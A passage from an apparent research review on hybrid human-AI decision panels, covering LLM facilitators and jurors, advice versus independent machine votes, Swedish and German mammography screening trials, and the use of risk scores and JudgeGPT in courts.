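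Córdova and colleagues also used a facilitator that lacked the facts, but had more success, in a study of 138 groups of three choosing a job candidate. Whenever someone posted a message, the facilitator, GPT-5, rated from 0 to 100 how much it would help to post a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a devil's-advocate message. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that message. Otherwise it stayed silent.

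Some groups had a facilitator whose messages everyone saw, while in others each member had a private facilitator. All three members chose the best candidate in 26 of 46 groups with either version (56.5%), compared with 15 of 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6%).

The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the different results. In the city task, all five members leaned towards the same wrong choice. In the hiring task, each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had no shared favourite to overcome. The hiring participants also knew they only had to count "exceptional" ratings, while the city groups had to judge how much each fact mattered. The hiring groups also had a newer model, which intervened when help seemed necessary. Because most of these groups received both summaries and devil's-advocate messages, the study can't show which helped.

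The scoring may also exaggerate how much the facilitator improved people's judgment. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as right only if all three members chose the best candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with a facilitator. In some groups, the facilitator might have helped persuade the third member when the other two would have been right anyway, and a majority rule would have counted those groups as right without any help. The gain may therefore be smaller for a panel that decides by majority than for a jury that must be unanimous.

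The private and shared facilitators seem to have worked differently. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. Groups with private facilitators showed no clear increase, but they repeated facts everyone already knew only about half as often. Participants preferred the shared version, and one with a private facilitator disliked that it "had different responses for every group member". This would be a serious objection on a jury, because the other jurors could not correct a private message that misstated the evidence.

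### Support for a junior dissenter

Arguing against a consensus is harder for someone who depends on the others for a job or a promotion. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* studies groups in which an LLM supports a dissenter who has less power than the rest. If the LLM raises an objection, the junior member only has to agree with it, which takes less courage than raising it alone.

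Such support could also backfire. If colleagues know that the LLM objects to every consensus, they may dismiss its objection as routine, even when the junior member sincerely shares it. The LLM might also argue a good point badly and discredit it before the junior member has explained it properly.

A devil's advocate also objects to correct decisions. In Tsuchiya and Baba's panels of AI advisers, a dissenter helped people keep a right answer but made them less willing to give up a wrong one. A facilitator that challenges every early agreement could have both effects, so researchers need to count both the right decisions it unsettles and the wrong ones it prevents.

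### How machines change the way people talk to each other

A machine that joins as an ordinary member can take up a large share of the conversation. *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026) describes an experiment by Nia Nixon and colleagues with 16 teams of two students and an AI teammate, and 17 teams of three students. Each team spent 18 minutes discussing by text a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI teammate was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, under the name Clever Lamarr.

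Students who worked with an AI teammate responded to each other less than students in all-human teams, and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. The AI talked the most but contributed the least new information. The more it dominated the conversation, the less valued the students felt.

Graffius, a consultant on teamwork, objects that this is evidence about one small model with a fixed personality, not about AI teammates in general. The teams also differed in their number of people, and students with only one human teammate might have responded to each other less even if the AI had said little. Because the researchers did not vary how much the AI talked, they could not establish that its talkativeness made students feel less valued. The experiment had no strong measure of decision quality, so the social drawbacks might have come with better decisions, worse ones or no change.

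A machine that talks a lot does not necessarily have much influence. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) also compared teams of two people and an AI with teams of three people. Word counts were more uneven in the teams with an AI, but people followed up its ideas less often than each other's and rarely endorsed them. The paper suggests that people may often have accepted the AI's contributions without discussing them. If so, little follow-up could indicate strong influence. Choi (2025) found that a GPT-4 teammate often became the main influence on a group's reasoning and decisions.

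Whether a machine crowds out human replies also depends on its design. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports that 63% of people who posted in human-only online discussions received no reply. The figure fell to 27% when generic AI participants joined, and to 21% when the AI participants had personas. People replied to each other less often with generic AI (0.35 replies per person, compared with 0.48 without AI), but about as often as before with the personas (0.50). An AI participant can therefore answer people who would otherwise get no reply, without reducing how often people reply to each other. But these were open online threads. Fewer people may go unanswered on a jury of twelve in one room, which would leave less need for a machine's replies.

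Machines can also affect the words people use with each other. In *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams*, Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl (2024) gave 20 teams a difficult puzzle and a voice assistant that was either helpful or misleading. Teams adopted the assistant's terms even when they did not trust it. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2026) report effects on shared language, attention and social cohesion across two randomized experiments.

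A machine facilitator's wording could matter in a trial, where the choice of words is often part of the dispute. If its summary refers to "the attack" and the defendant claims self-defence, jurors who pick up the phrase may begin to talk as though they had already rejected that claim. A court could check the summaries for such wording, but would find it harder to detect its influence on what the jurors later said to each other.

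### The nearest test of a hybrid jury

Carro and colleagues came closest to testing a hybrid jury in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject. In one case, they had to decide whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had funded research into them and concluded they were not viable. Participants then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, and chose again.

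After that, they entered a chat room. Some deliberated with one to three other people, and others with two LLMs, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Finally, each participant gave a third answer alone.

| Participants | Right before the debate | Right after reading the debate | Right after deliberating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 who deliberated with two LLMs | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| 127 who deliberated with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |

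Participants read the debate before they entered the chat room, so only the change between the last two columns can reflect the LLM jurors' influence. Of the 105 people who deliberated with the LLMs, nine then switched to the right answer and six to the wrong one, a net gain of three right answers. Among the 127 who deliberated with other people, there was a net loss of one. Neither change was statistically significant.

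The gain from reading the debate varied widely between samples. Both sets of participants read a debate under the same rules, but one gained 3.8 percentage points and the other 11.0. In a separate experiment without deliberation, 92 people gained 16.3 points. Given this variation, a gain of 2.9 points is weak evidence about whether LLM jurors help.

During deliberation, people's average confidence rose by about five points on a scale from 0 to 100, whether the other members were people or LLMs. When people instead heard only one side, from a single LLM that argued for one statement and answered questions, their confidence rose from 57 to 73 while their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

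Unlike jurors, the LLMs could not respond to a participant's particular doubts, because they had written their arguments beforehand. The researchers had also assigned their sides, with one LLM arguing for the true statement and the other for the false one, which made their role closer to a lawyer's than a juror's. Two LLMs that had judged the question for themselves might well have agreed. The participant would then have faced a united majority, which made people especially likely to switch in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment. Making the LLMs disagree removed much of the potential benefit of two well-informed colleagues and much of the potential harm of two mistaken ones.

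Participants did not know which of the others were machines, and each LLM had a fictional demographic profile, so the experiment cannot show how people would treat a juror they knew to be a machine. The group also did not have to reach a verdict. Carro and colleagues scored each person's final answer, so the LLMs' votes never counted and they were closer to advisers than jurors.

### Voting instead of talking

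Carro and colleagues also tested what would have happened if people had voted without deliberating. They sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 artificial groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Both gains were statistically significant and larger than those from any other group procedure in the study.

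Much of voting's apparent advantage follows from Condorcet's arithmetic. When three independent members are each right about half the time, every percentage point they gain in individual accuracy raises the accuracy of their majority by about 1.5 points. The people in these groups improved by 13 points on average after reading the debate, and their majority votes improved by 19.4 points, close to the expected gain of about 19.5.

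These gains also include the effect of reading the debate, so they do not measure how voting compares with deliberation. People were right 62.2% of the time after deliberating with other people, almost the same as the 62.5% for majority votes. This suggests that a panel could skip the discussion in a task like this without becoming less accurate. In a hidden profile task, however, a group that votes without talking will usually choose wrongly.

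After the debate, weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more of the 72 groups, though confidence was somewhat related to accuracy. In a larger set of participants, 61% were right after the debate, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more. A panel that wants to weight votes this way should probably collect confidence ratings before deliberation, since deliberation raised confidence without improving accuracy.

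### When a correct minority gives way

In further experiments, Carro and colleagues assembled panels made entirely of LLMs. They instructed each LLM to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic, and gave one side of every panel a majority of one. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Varied panels drew on five models and gave each member a different demographic profile.

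Deliberation helped only the varied panels. In varied panels of seven, the share of members with the right answer rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. In uniform panels of seven, it slipped from 50.9% to 48.1%. The researchers also looked at members who had started in the minority and counted how often they changed their answer:

| LLM panel | Minority members who gave up a right answer | Minority members who gave up a wrong answer |
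|---|---|---|
| Three, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three, varied | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven, varied | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Minority members of uniform panels were more likely to give way when they were right than when they were wrong, while those in varied panels were more likely to give way when they were wrong. This contrast was clear for panels of seven but could have been due to chance for panels of three. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate in the end than panels of three.

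The benefit of variety may not carry over to a trial. The LLMs had probably learned the true facts during training, and the false beliefs came only from their instructions. The varied panels started with more right answers, which suggests that some of their members resisted the false beliefs. Discussion could have spread knowledge that those members already had. In a trial, an LLM would not normally have learned from its training whether the defendant was guilty. The researchers also changed the models and the demographic profiles together, so they could not tell which kind of variety mattered.

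Requiring agreement made it harder for a minority to hold out. In uniform panels of three, 25% of minority members changed their answer when the panel could remain divided, and 54% did so when it had to agree. Among panels that had to agree and began with a majority instructed to believe the truth, the share with the right answer fell from 92.6% to 81.9% during deliberation. Deadlock may account for much of that fall, because the researchers counted a panel that could not agree as wrong. When a real jury deadlocks, a retrial often follows, which is costly but gives another chance to reach the right verdict.

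## Whether a machine should vote independently or give advice

A panel that uses a machine's judgment has to choose whether its human members see that judgment before they decide. If they do, the machine is an adviser, and the result depends on how well people can tell its good advice from its bad. If they don't, the machine can vote independently, and the panel settles any disagreement by its verdict rule. Researchers have tested machines as advisers far more often than as independent voters.

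### What advice achieves on average

Vaccaro and colleagues gathered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people and machines each did alone and how well they did together. The 106 experiments produced 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the machine's input.

Because the experiments scored different tasks in different ways, the researchers converted the results to a common scale called Hedges' $g$. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is

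$$g = \frac{\text{average score of the combination} - \text{average score of the baseline}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}.$$

A $g$ of 0 means no difference. If scores follow a bell curve, a $g$ of 0.5 means the average combination scored higher than about 69% of the baseline scores.

On average, the combinations did substantially better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64), which is called augmentation. They did not show synergy, because they did worse than whichever of the human and the machine was better alone ($g$ = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

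The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the machine, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$). When the machine was better, the combination did worse than the machine alone ($g = -0.54$). In the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, people with advice were right 69% of the time and the machine alone 73%. In the same experiment, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice from a machine that was right 73% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a machine.

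A simpler explanation for part of the split is how accurate people were, compared with the machine, before they received advice. Advice raised accuracy by 14 percentage points for hotel reviews and by only 9 for birds, but the people judging reviews started 18 points behind the machine, while the people identifying birds started ahead of it. Advice can therefore help people a great deal without producing synergy. Across all the experiments, people gained more from the machine when it was better than they were.

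Combinations of people and machines did worse than the better of the two alone at choosing between set options ($g = -0.27$), which is what a jury does. They did better at creating things such as text or images ($g = 0.19$), although that gain could be due to chance. Showing people the machine's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular system.

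### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that these experiments made people look worse at using advice than they could be. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that a typical participant had one session with no practice, judged about 30 cases and never learned which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants that feedback.

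Studies with feedback tended to report better results ($g$ = 0.12) than studies without it ($g$ = −0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the machine explained its answers, with $g$ = 0.30 for studies with feedback and $g$ = −0.31 for those without. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn how far to trust them.

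The second of those figures rests on only 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly chose which participants got feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Feedback can also fail, as it did for the physicians who treated an invented disease, learned each patient's outcome and still trusted meaningless labels. Berger and colleagues accept that feedback teaches little when it is late or unreliable.

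Jurors with a machine adviser would resemble the participants who had no feedback, because a juror usually sits on one trial and never learns whether the verdict was correct. A radiologist, by contrast, can learn from biopsies whether the software was right.

People could also learn from a machine and then judge without it. In *Tool and Trainer?*, people who had practised cancer diagnosis with a machine's help and then worked alone were right 71.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those who had never had its help. Majority votes were right 73.3% of the time in the first group and 70.5% in the second, although the first group's votes fell slightly further short of what independent voters would have achieved.

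### A second human instead of advice

The hybrid confirmation tree adds a second human, who has seen neither opinion, only when the first human and the machine disagree. The machine votes, but a decision passes only if at least one human reached it independently.

Across six datasets, Berger and colleagues found in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that the procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among three humans and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. The advantage is greatest when the machine is at least as accurate as the people and makes different mistakes. If people often make the same mistakes as each other but the machine does not, a slightly less accurate machine can be a better third voter than another person.

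*Beyond AI advice* compares the tree with ordinary advice. Berger and colleagues used ten datasets from earlier experiments, with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases, from medical images to online reviews. To measure the effect of advice, they took the final answers of people who had seen the machine's opinion. To simulate the tree, they took answers from people who had not seen the machine's opinion and tried every possible pair as first judge and tiebreaker.

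The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. The tree needed a second human in 22% of cases for book reviews and up to 49% for hotel reviews.

The difference comes from cases where the first human and the machine disagreed:

| | Machine was right (21% of all cases) | Machine was wrong (13% of all cases) |
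|---|---|---|
| Advised person ended with the right answer | 34% | 80% |
| Tiebreaker chose the right answer | 71% | 47% |

Advised people mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. This protected them from bad advice, but they also ignored most of the good advice. Tiebreakers had no first answer to defend. In every 100 cases, using a tiebreaker gains about eight right answers when the machine is right and loses about four when it is wrong. The net gain of three or four is close to the pooled result.

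Radiologists report the same stubbornness. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about software that looks for bleeding in the brain. About half (51%) agreed that they trusted the software when it confirmed their own reading, but only 3% agreed that they trusted it when it contradicted them. A machine adviser cannot correct people's mistakes if they believe it only when it agrees with them.

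But the clinicians who diagnosed ear diseases were less stubborn. They did better than the average tiebreaker in these ten datasets, both when the machine was right and when it was wrong. A clinic with similar staff might do better with advice than with a tree, so it should measure how its staff respond to advice before choosing.

The kind of error matters as well. The tree was better than advice at catching true positives, such as real cancers, in all ten datasets, but better at recognising true negatives in only five. That may suit a screening clinic, but it would be less attractive in a criminal court, where a false positive means convicting an innocent person.

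Adding explanations to the advice usually did not make it as accurate as the tree. Four of the experiments also tested a total of 16 versions of advice with explanations. The tree was more accurate than 11 of them, about as accurate as two and less accurate than three. Those three all involved hotel reviews, where people were right only 51% of the time without help, so their tiebreaking votes were close to chance.

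The tree's accuracy therefore depends on who breaks the tie. When the first judge was one of the weaker performers, the tree was 17 points more accurate than giving that judge advice if the tiebreaker was strong, and one point less accurate if the tiebreaker was weak. Berger and colleagues recommend reserving the best people for breaking ties, since they are needed only when the first human and the machine disagree. NHS breast screening already does something similar by sending disagreements to a consultant.

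The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers assembled these panels from answers people had given in other experiments, rather than observing real panels. Each "tiebreaker" had judged an ordinary case, without knowing that anyone disagreed about it. A real tiebreaker would know that the case was contested, and might look harder or become more hesitant. The first judge might also take less care if they knew that a machine was judging the same case.

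The tree also uses more human labour than advice does, because it calls in a second person for about a third of cases, while an advised person works alone. Some of the tree's advantage may come from the extra person, and the study did not test what would happen if an advised person could also call in a colleague. The tree would require more extra labour in a trial than in a clinic, because a second judge would have to sit through the whole trial in case the first disagreed with the machine, whereas a second radiologist can look at an image only when needed.

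### Combining doctors' diagnoses with those of LLMs

Independent votes can also help when there are many possible answers. Zöller and colleagues combined ranked lists of diagnoses from physicians and LLMs. Four of the five LLMs were more accurate than the average physician, but adding one physician's list still improved every LLM's results. Even the weakest LLM generally helped the physicians a little.

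A combined vote can rank the right diagnosis first even when neither the physician nor the LLM did, because it does not have to choose one party over the other. Suppose the physician ranks the right disease second and the LLM ranks it third, while their other suggestions differ. That disease can then rise to the top because it is on both lists.

How much a physician or an LLM added depended on who was already in the group. Individual physicians left the right diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, and the LLMs supplied it in 31% to 51% of those cases. Groups of five physicians missed it in only 22% of cases, and the LLMs supplied it in 17% to 32% of those. Adding a physician helped the best LLM least, since a more accurate machine leaves fewer mistakes for people to correct.

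Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper limit on what hospitals could expect. The cases came from an educational platform, whose editors may have left out both the most common and the most difficult ones. The study also scored diagnoses without considering treatment, so a group that gets more diagnoses right could still do harm if its remaining mistakes lead to dangerous treatment. The LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, so the gain from adding a physician may have changed.

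### Breast screening as a working hybrid panel

Breast screening provides evidence from panels that made real decisions. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists read each mammogram separately. If either finds something suspicious, two radiologists, possibly different ones, discuss the images and decide whether to recall the woman.

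Danish figures show how much a second reader adds. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, the first reader caught 63.5% of cancers, the second 67.8% and the full procedure 74.0%. If the readers had missed cancers independently, at least one of them would have flagged

$$1 - (1-0.635)(1-0.678) \approx 88\%.$$

A third reader, who settled disagreements, dismissed some of the flagged cancers. But this reader recognised 91% of the cancers that came up for a decision, so the dismissals cannot explain the whole gap. The first two readers must often have missed the same cancers. Software alone caught about 63%, a similar share to the first reader, so its value on a panel depends on whether it catches cancers that the human readers miss.

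The ScreenTrustCAD trial tested this in Stockholm with 55,581 women. A commercial program was a voting member at first and an adviser in the discussions. Because the program and both radiologists had read every scan without seeing each other's readings, Dembrower and colleagues could count what each combination would have sent to discussion:

| First-stage readers | Scans sent to discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found |
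|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the program | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The program alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the program | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

The panels in the first two rows both have two readers, whereas Lehnen and colleagues added the program as an extra reader. With the program in place of the second radiologist, the panel missed eight cancers that only that radiologist had flagged and caught 19 that only the program had flagged. The new pair sent 21% more scans to discussion, but the discussions removed so many false alarms that 4% fewer women were recalled. The hospital would also need only one radiologist to read each scan instead of two.

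In the third row, two radiologists still decided whom to recall, so the row does not describe screening without humans. It is also less certain than it looks, because the people at the discussion knew when a radiologist had flagged the same scan as the program. If no radiologist had read the scan first, they would have had only the program's flag and might have decided differently.

### How the discussions treated the program's flags

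The trial's follow-up shows how much those decisions depended on who had raised the flag. Besides the scans that only one reader had flagged, AuntMinnie's report covers those with several flags. The last column is the product of the two rates before it:

| Who flagged the scan | Women recalled | Recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
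| The program | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| The program and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

In the discussions, radiologists recalled more women when two radiologists had flagged the scan and the program had not than when one radiologist and the program had both flagged it. Yet they found about seven times as many cancers per 1,000 flagged scans in the second group, so those flags were much stronger evidence of cancer. The radiologists seem to have counted human flags when they should have given more weight to the program's.

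Dembrower and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were more inclined to dismiss the program's flags because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing. That knowledge was relevant evidence, so some caution was reasonable. The follow-up study adds that the program may have flagged signs that are hard for people to see, in which case the low recall rate need not reflect distrust. Its researchers planned to look for cancers that appeared later among the women who were sent home.

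This matters for the confirmation tree, whose simulated tiebreakers did not know that a machine was involved. The Stockholm radiologists knew that, and they also knew what their colleagues had said. A hospital could measure how much knowing the source of the flag affects decisions by hiding the source in a random half of its discussions.

### A program that decides how many people look

The MASAI trial, also in Sweden, used a different design. A program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. It thus advised them, but its score also determined how many of them read each scan.

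The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to ordinary double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the new procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers does not by itself show that screening has improved. Researchers also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal result and the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed the women for two years and found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals as 82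 and 93.

The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did. The result does not establish a decrease, although the group with the program also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers.

Gommers and colleagues also report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the program and 73.8% without it, with no difference in how often healthy women received an all-clear. The first figure follows from the detection rates:

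$$\frac{6.4}{6.4+1.55} \approx 80.5\%.$$

Finding harmless tumours would also raise this percentage, because the calculation counts every detected tumour. The program's group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm, but two years is too short to tell.

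MASAI's 29% increase and ScreenTrustCAD's 4% do not show that advice works better than an independent vote. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against pooling the trials because they addressed different questions. They also used different programs and thresholds, and neither randomly assigned some women to a program that votes and others to one that advises.

In Germany, radiologists have received AI advice after making their own judgment. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a program that labels low-risk scans as normal and warns radiologists who are about to clear a scan it rates as highly suspicious. Among 260,739 women, radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077 (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

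The "normal" labels may have made radiologists less watchful. Among scans with this label, screening found 1.3 cancers per 10,000. In a control group, whose radiologists did not see the labels, it found 2.3 per 10,000 among scans that the program would have labelled normal. But these figures are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and differences in how radiologists chose and read scans made the groups less comparable.

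### When machines become more accurate than people

When each human is right 70% of the time, the tree is less accurate than the machine alone once the machine's accuracy exceeds 84.5%. If the two humans' errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9% of cases and would outvote the machine, so the tree would be right only 91% of the time even with a perfect machine.

Advice has no such ceiling, but people have to follow it. Let $p$ be a person's accuracy alone and $a$ the machine's. Let $H$ be the share of right advice the person accepts after disagreeing, and $F$ the share of wrong advice. Berger and colleagues give the advised person's accuracy as

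$$pa + p(1-a)(1-F) + (1-p)aH.$$

With a perfect machine, an advised person's accuracy is $p + (1-p)H$, where $p$ is the person's accuracy without advice and $H$ is the share of the machine's corrections they accept. A person who is right 70% of the time and accepts 34% of corrections would reach only 80%. To beat the tree, that person would have to accept more than 70% of corrections. In the hotel-review task, where the machine was right 87% of the time and people 51%, accepting more advice would alone have made advised people at least as accurate as the tree.

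Someone who accepts all of the machine's advice is as accurate as the machine but no longer checks it. If the machine becomes less reliable, perhaps because a hospital has bought new scanners, that person's accuracy will fall with it. A tiebreaker who judges independently still gives some protection, and frequent disagreements would alert the hospital to the problem.

A third design gives people only the cases where the machine is unsure. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this design on fact-checking 1,918 statements by an AI system. The machine checker was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people 75.1%. The machine checked each statement 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching answers as its confidence. They sent the 280 statements with the lowest confidence to people. On those statements, the majority vote among people was right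 71.3% of the time and the machine 60.5%, so using the human answers raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the machine helped people with these difficult cases by showing them only search results and quotations. When it showed its verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much in these cases, where it was least reliable. This design achieved synergy even though the machine was better overall, because people were still better at some identifiable cases.

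The benefit of combining people and machines can disappear, and Jain and colleagues call it "a moving target". As the fact-checkers gained experience, the search results stopped helping them, and more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. If the machine improves too, people may eventually do no better than it on any group of cases, and sending them the difficult ones would then only add errors.

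Breast screening may not have reached that point. Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, judged that programs could match individual radiologists but not systems with several readers. Newer software does not always close the gap. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one program on Norwegian data. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%, but the figure stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which radiologists had missed or could not yet have seen. The paper suggests that software working alone may be nearing a limit on these images.

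Sending only uncertain cases to people also carries a risk that the tree avoids, which is that nobody reviews the cases where the machine gives a wrong answer with high confidence. A hospital could measure how often this happens by having radiologists read a random sample of the machine's high-confidence scans, without telling them which scans those were.

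## What has happened in courts and boardrooms

Courts have mostly used machines to advise judges who decide alone. The best-studied tools are risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. A research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that these scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges often override them.

Most of these tools are simpler than the term AI suggests. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a well-known American tool for decisions before trial, adds up points for nine facts about the defendant. Researchers often measure the accuracy of such tools by pairing defendants who reoffended with defendants who did not, and counting how often the one who reoffended had the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. In studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, the figure was 64% to 73%, so a judge has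 good reason not to follow a score blindly.

The field evidence is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. A meta-analysis of 22 studies found that when courts used a risk tool, the odds of going to jail were 37% lower and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but the first, if real, would cut the share of defendants jailed to about 39% in a court that had jailed half of them. The risk of bias is a better reason for doubt, and it was serious in more than half of the studies. Such studies typically compare a court before and after it adopts a tool, and the court may change other policies at the same time.

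### The trial in Dane County

Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues avoided that problem with the first randomized trial of a risk score in a working court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial covered 1,891 cases, and the judge received the PSA's recommendation in a randomly selected share of them. The judge could release the defendant on a signature or require small or large cash bail.

Judges who received the recommendation followed it in 70% of cases. Their decisions were no better or worse overall. They were about as likely as judges without it to be lenient with someone who went on to reoffend, and about as likely to be strict with someone who would not have. This was true for men and women and across racial groups.

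The trial is good evidence against a large improvement, but it could have missed one of two or three percentage points. About 30% of defendants had the main outcomes the researchers counted. If the cases were split evenly between the two groups, chance alone could make the groups' rates differ by about four points in either direction.

The 70% figure does not measure how much the judges relied on the score either, because a judge who never looked at the recommendation would still sometimes make the recommended decision. To measure the score's influence, researchers have to compare that figure with how often judges in the control group made the recommended decision without seeing the recommendation.

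These results differ from the laboratory experiments in which pilots and radiologists followed wrong advice. They are closer to a laboratory study in which people predicting reoffending changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing a risk score. In Virginia, where judges receive a score at sentencing, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that its influence shrank over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not show judges relying too heavily on these tools. But frequent overrides do not rule out automation bias, because the advice the judges rejected may not have been the advice that was wrong.

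### When a judge should override a score

If a judge and a score make opposite predictions about whether someone will reoffend, one of them must be right. Assuming that false positives and false negatives are equally bad, overriding the score therefore improves predictions only if the judge is right in more than half of these cases.

Judges in Dane County had good reason to override the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following its recommendations would have produced more errors than the judges made without it, because more people who were not going to reoffend would have faced cash bail. Requiring judges to follow the PSA would probably have made their decisions worse.

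Judges in New York could have cut jailing by about 42% without increasing crime if they had followed an experimental program. They released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. They also tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Researchers trained a model to imitate these judges, and its decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges' own. The model had learned the judges' general habits but not their case-to-case inconsistencies.

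Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that a minority made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. Both groups used information that the algorithm left out, but it improved only the first group's decisions. This explanation is tentative because the study included so few judges.

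Judges may also override a score for reasons that have nothing to do with prediction. In Virginia, judges departed from the score according to the offender's age, marital status and employment, usually giving more lenient sentences. A judge may think that a young offender deserves a second chance even if young people reoffend more often. Virginia judges also departed from the score in ways that gave Black offenders longer sentences, which is much harder to defend. To find out whether its judges override well, a court would have to record their reasons as well as the outcomes.

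### A chatbot for Pakistan's judges

An LLM can do much more of a judge's work than a risk score can. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested an LLM assistant called JudgeGPT in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and a backlog of more than two million cases. JudgeGPT combined OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a search engine for about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and laws. It advised judges by answering questions and drafting text, but they remained responsible for their decisions.

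The trial included 1,559 volunteers from 118 courts, about half of the country's trial judges. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of very unequal size, because the judicial academy wanted most of them to receive the tool and the training:

| Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training | Logins per judge, compared with no access | Prompts per judge, compared with no access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
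| 1,197 | Yes | Six lectures on using JudgeGPT | +56 | +212 |
| 180 | Yes | General course on technology and law | +10 | +25 |
| 182 | No | General course on technology and law | – | – |

Judges trained to use JudgeGPT sent it about eight times as many prompts as judges who had access but only general training. They also asked it more often to improve or summarise text and less often to answer open-ended legal questions, which their course had warned were especially likely to produce invented answers.

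In a survey about three months after the training, 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT said they frequently used generative AI, presumably public chatbots, so the trial did not compare AI users with non-users. The figure was about 13 percentage points higher among judges with JudgeGPT and the targeted training.

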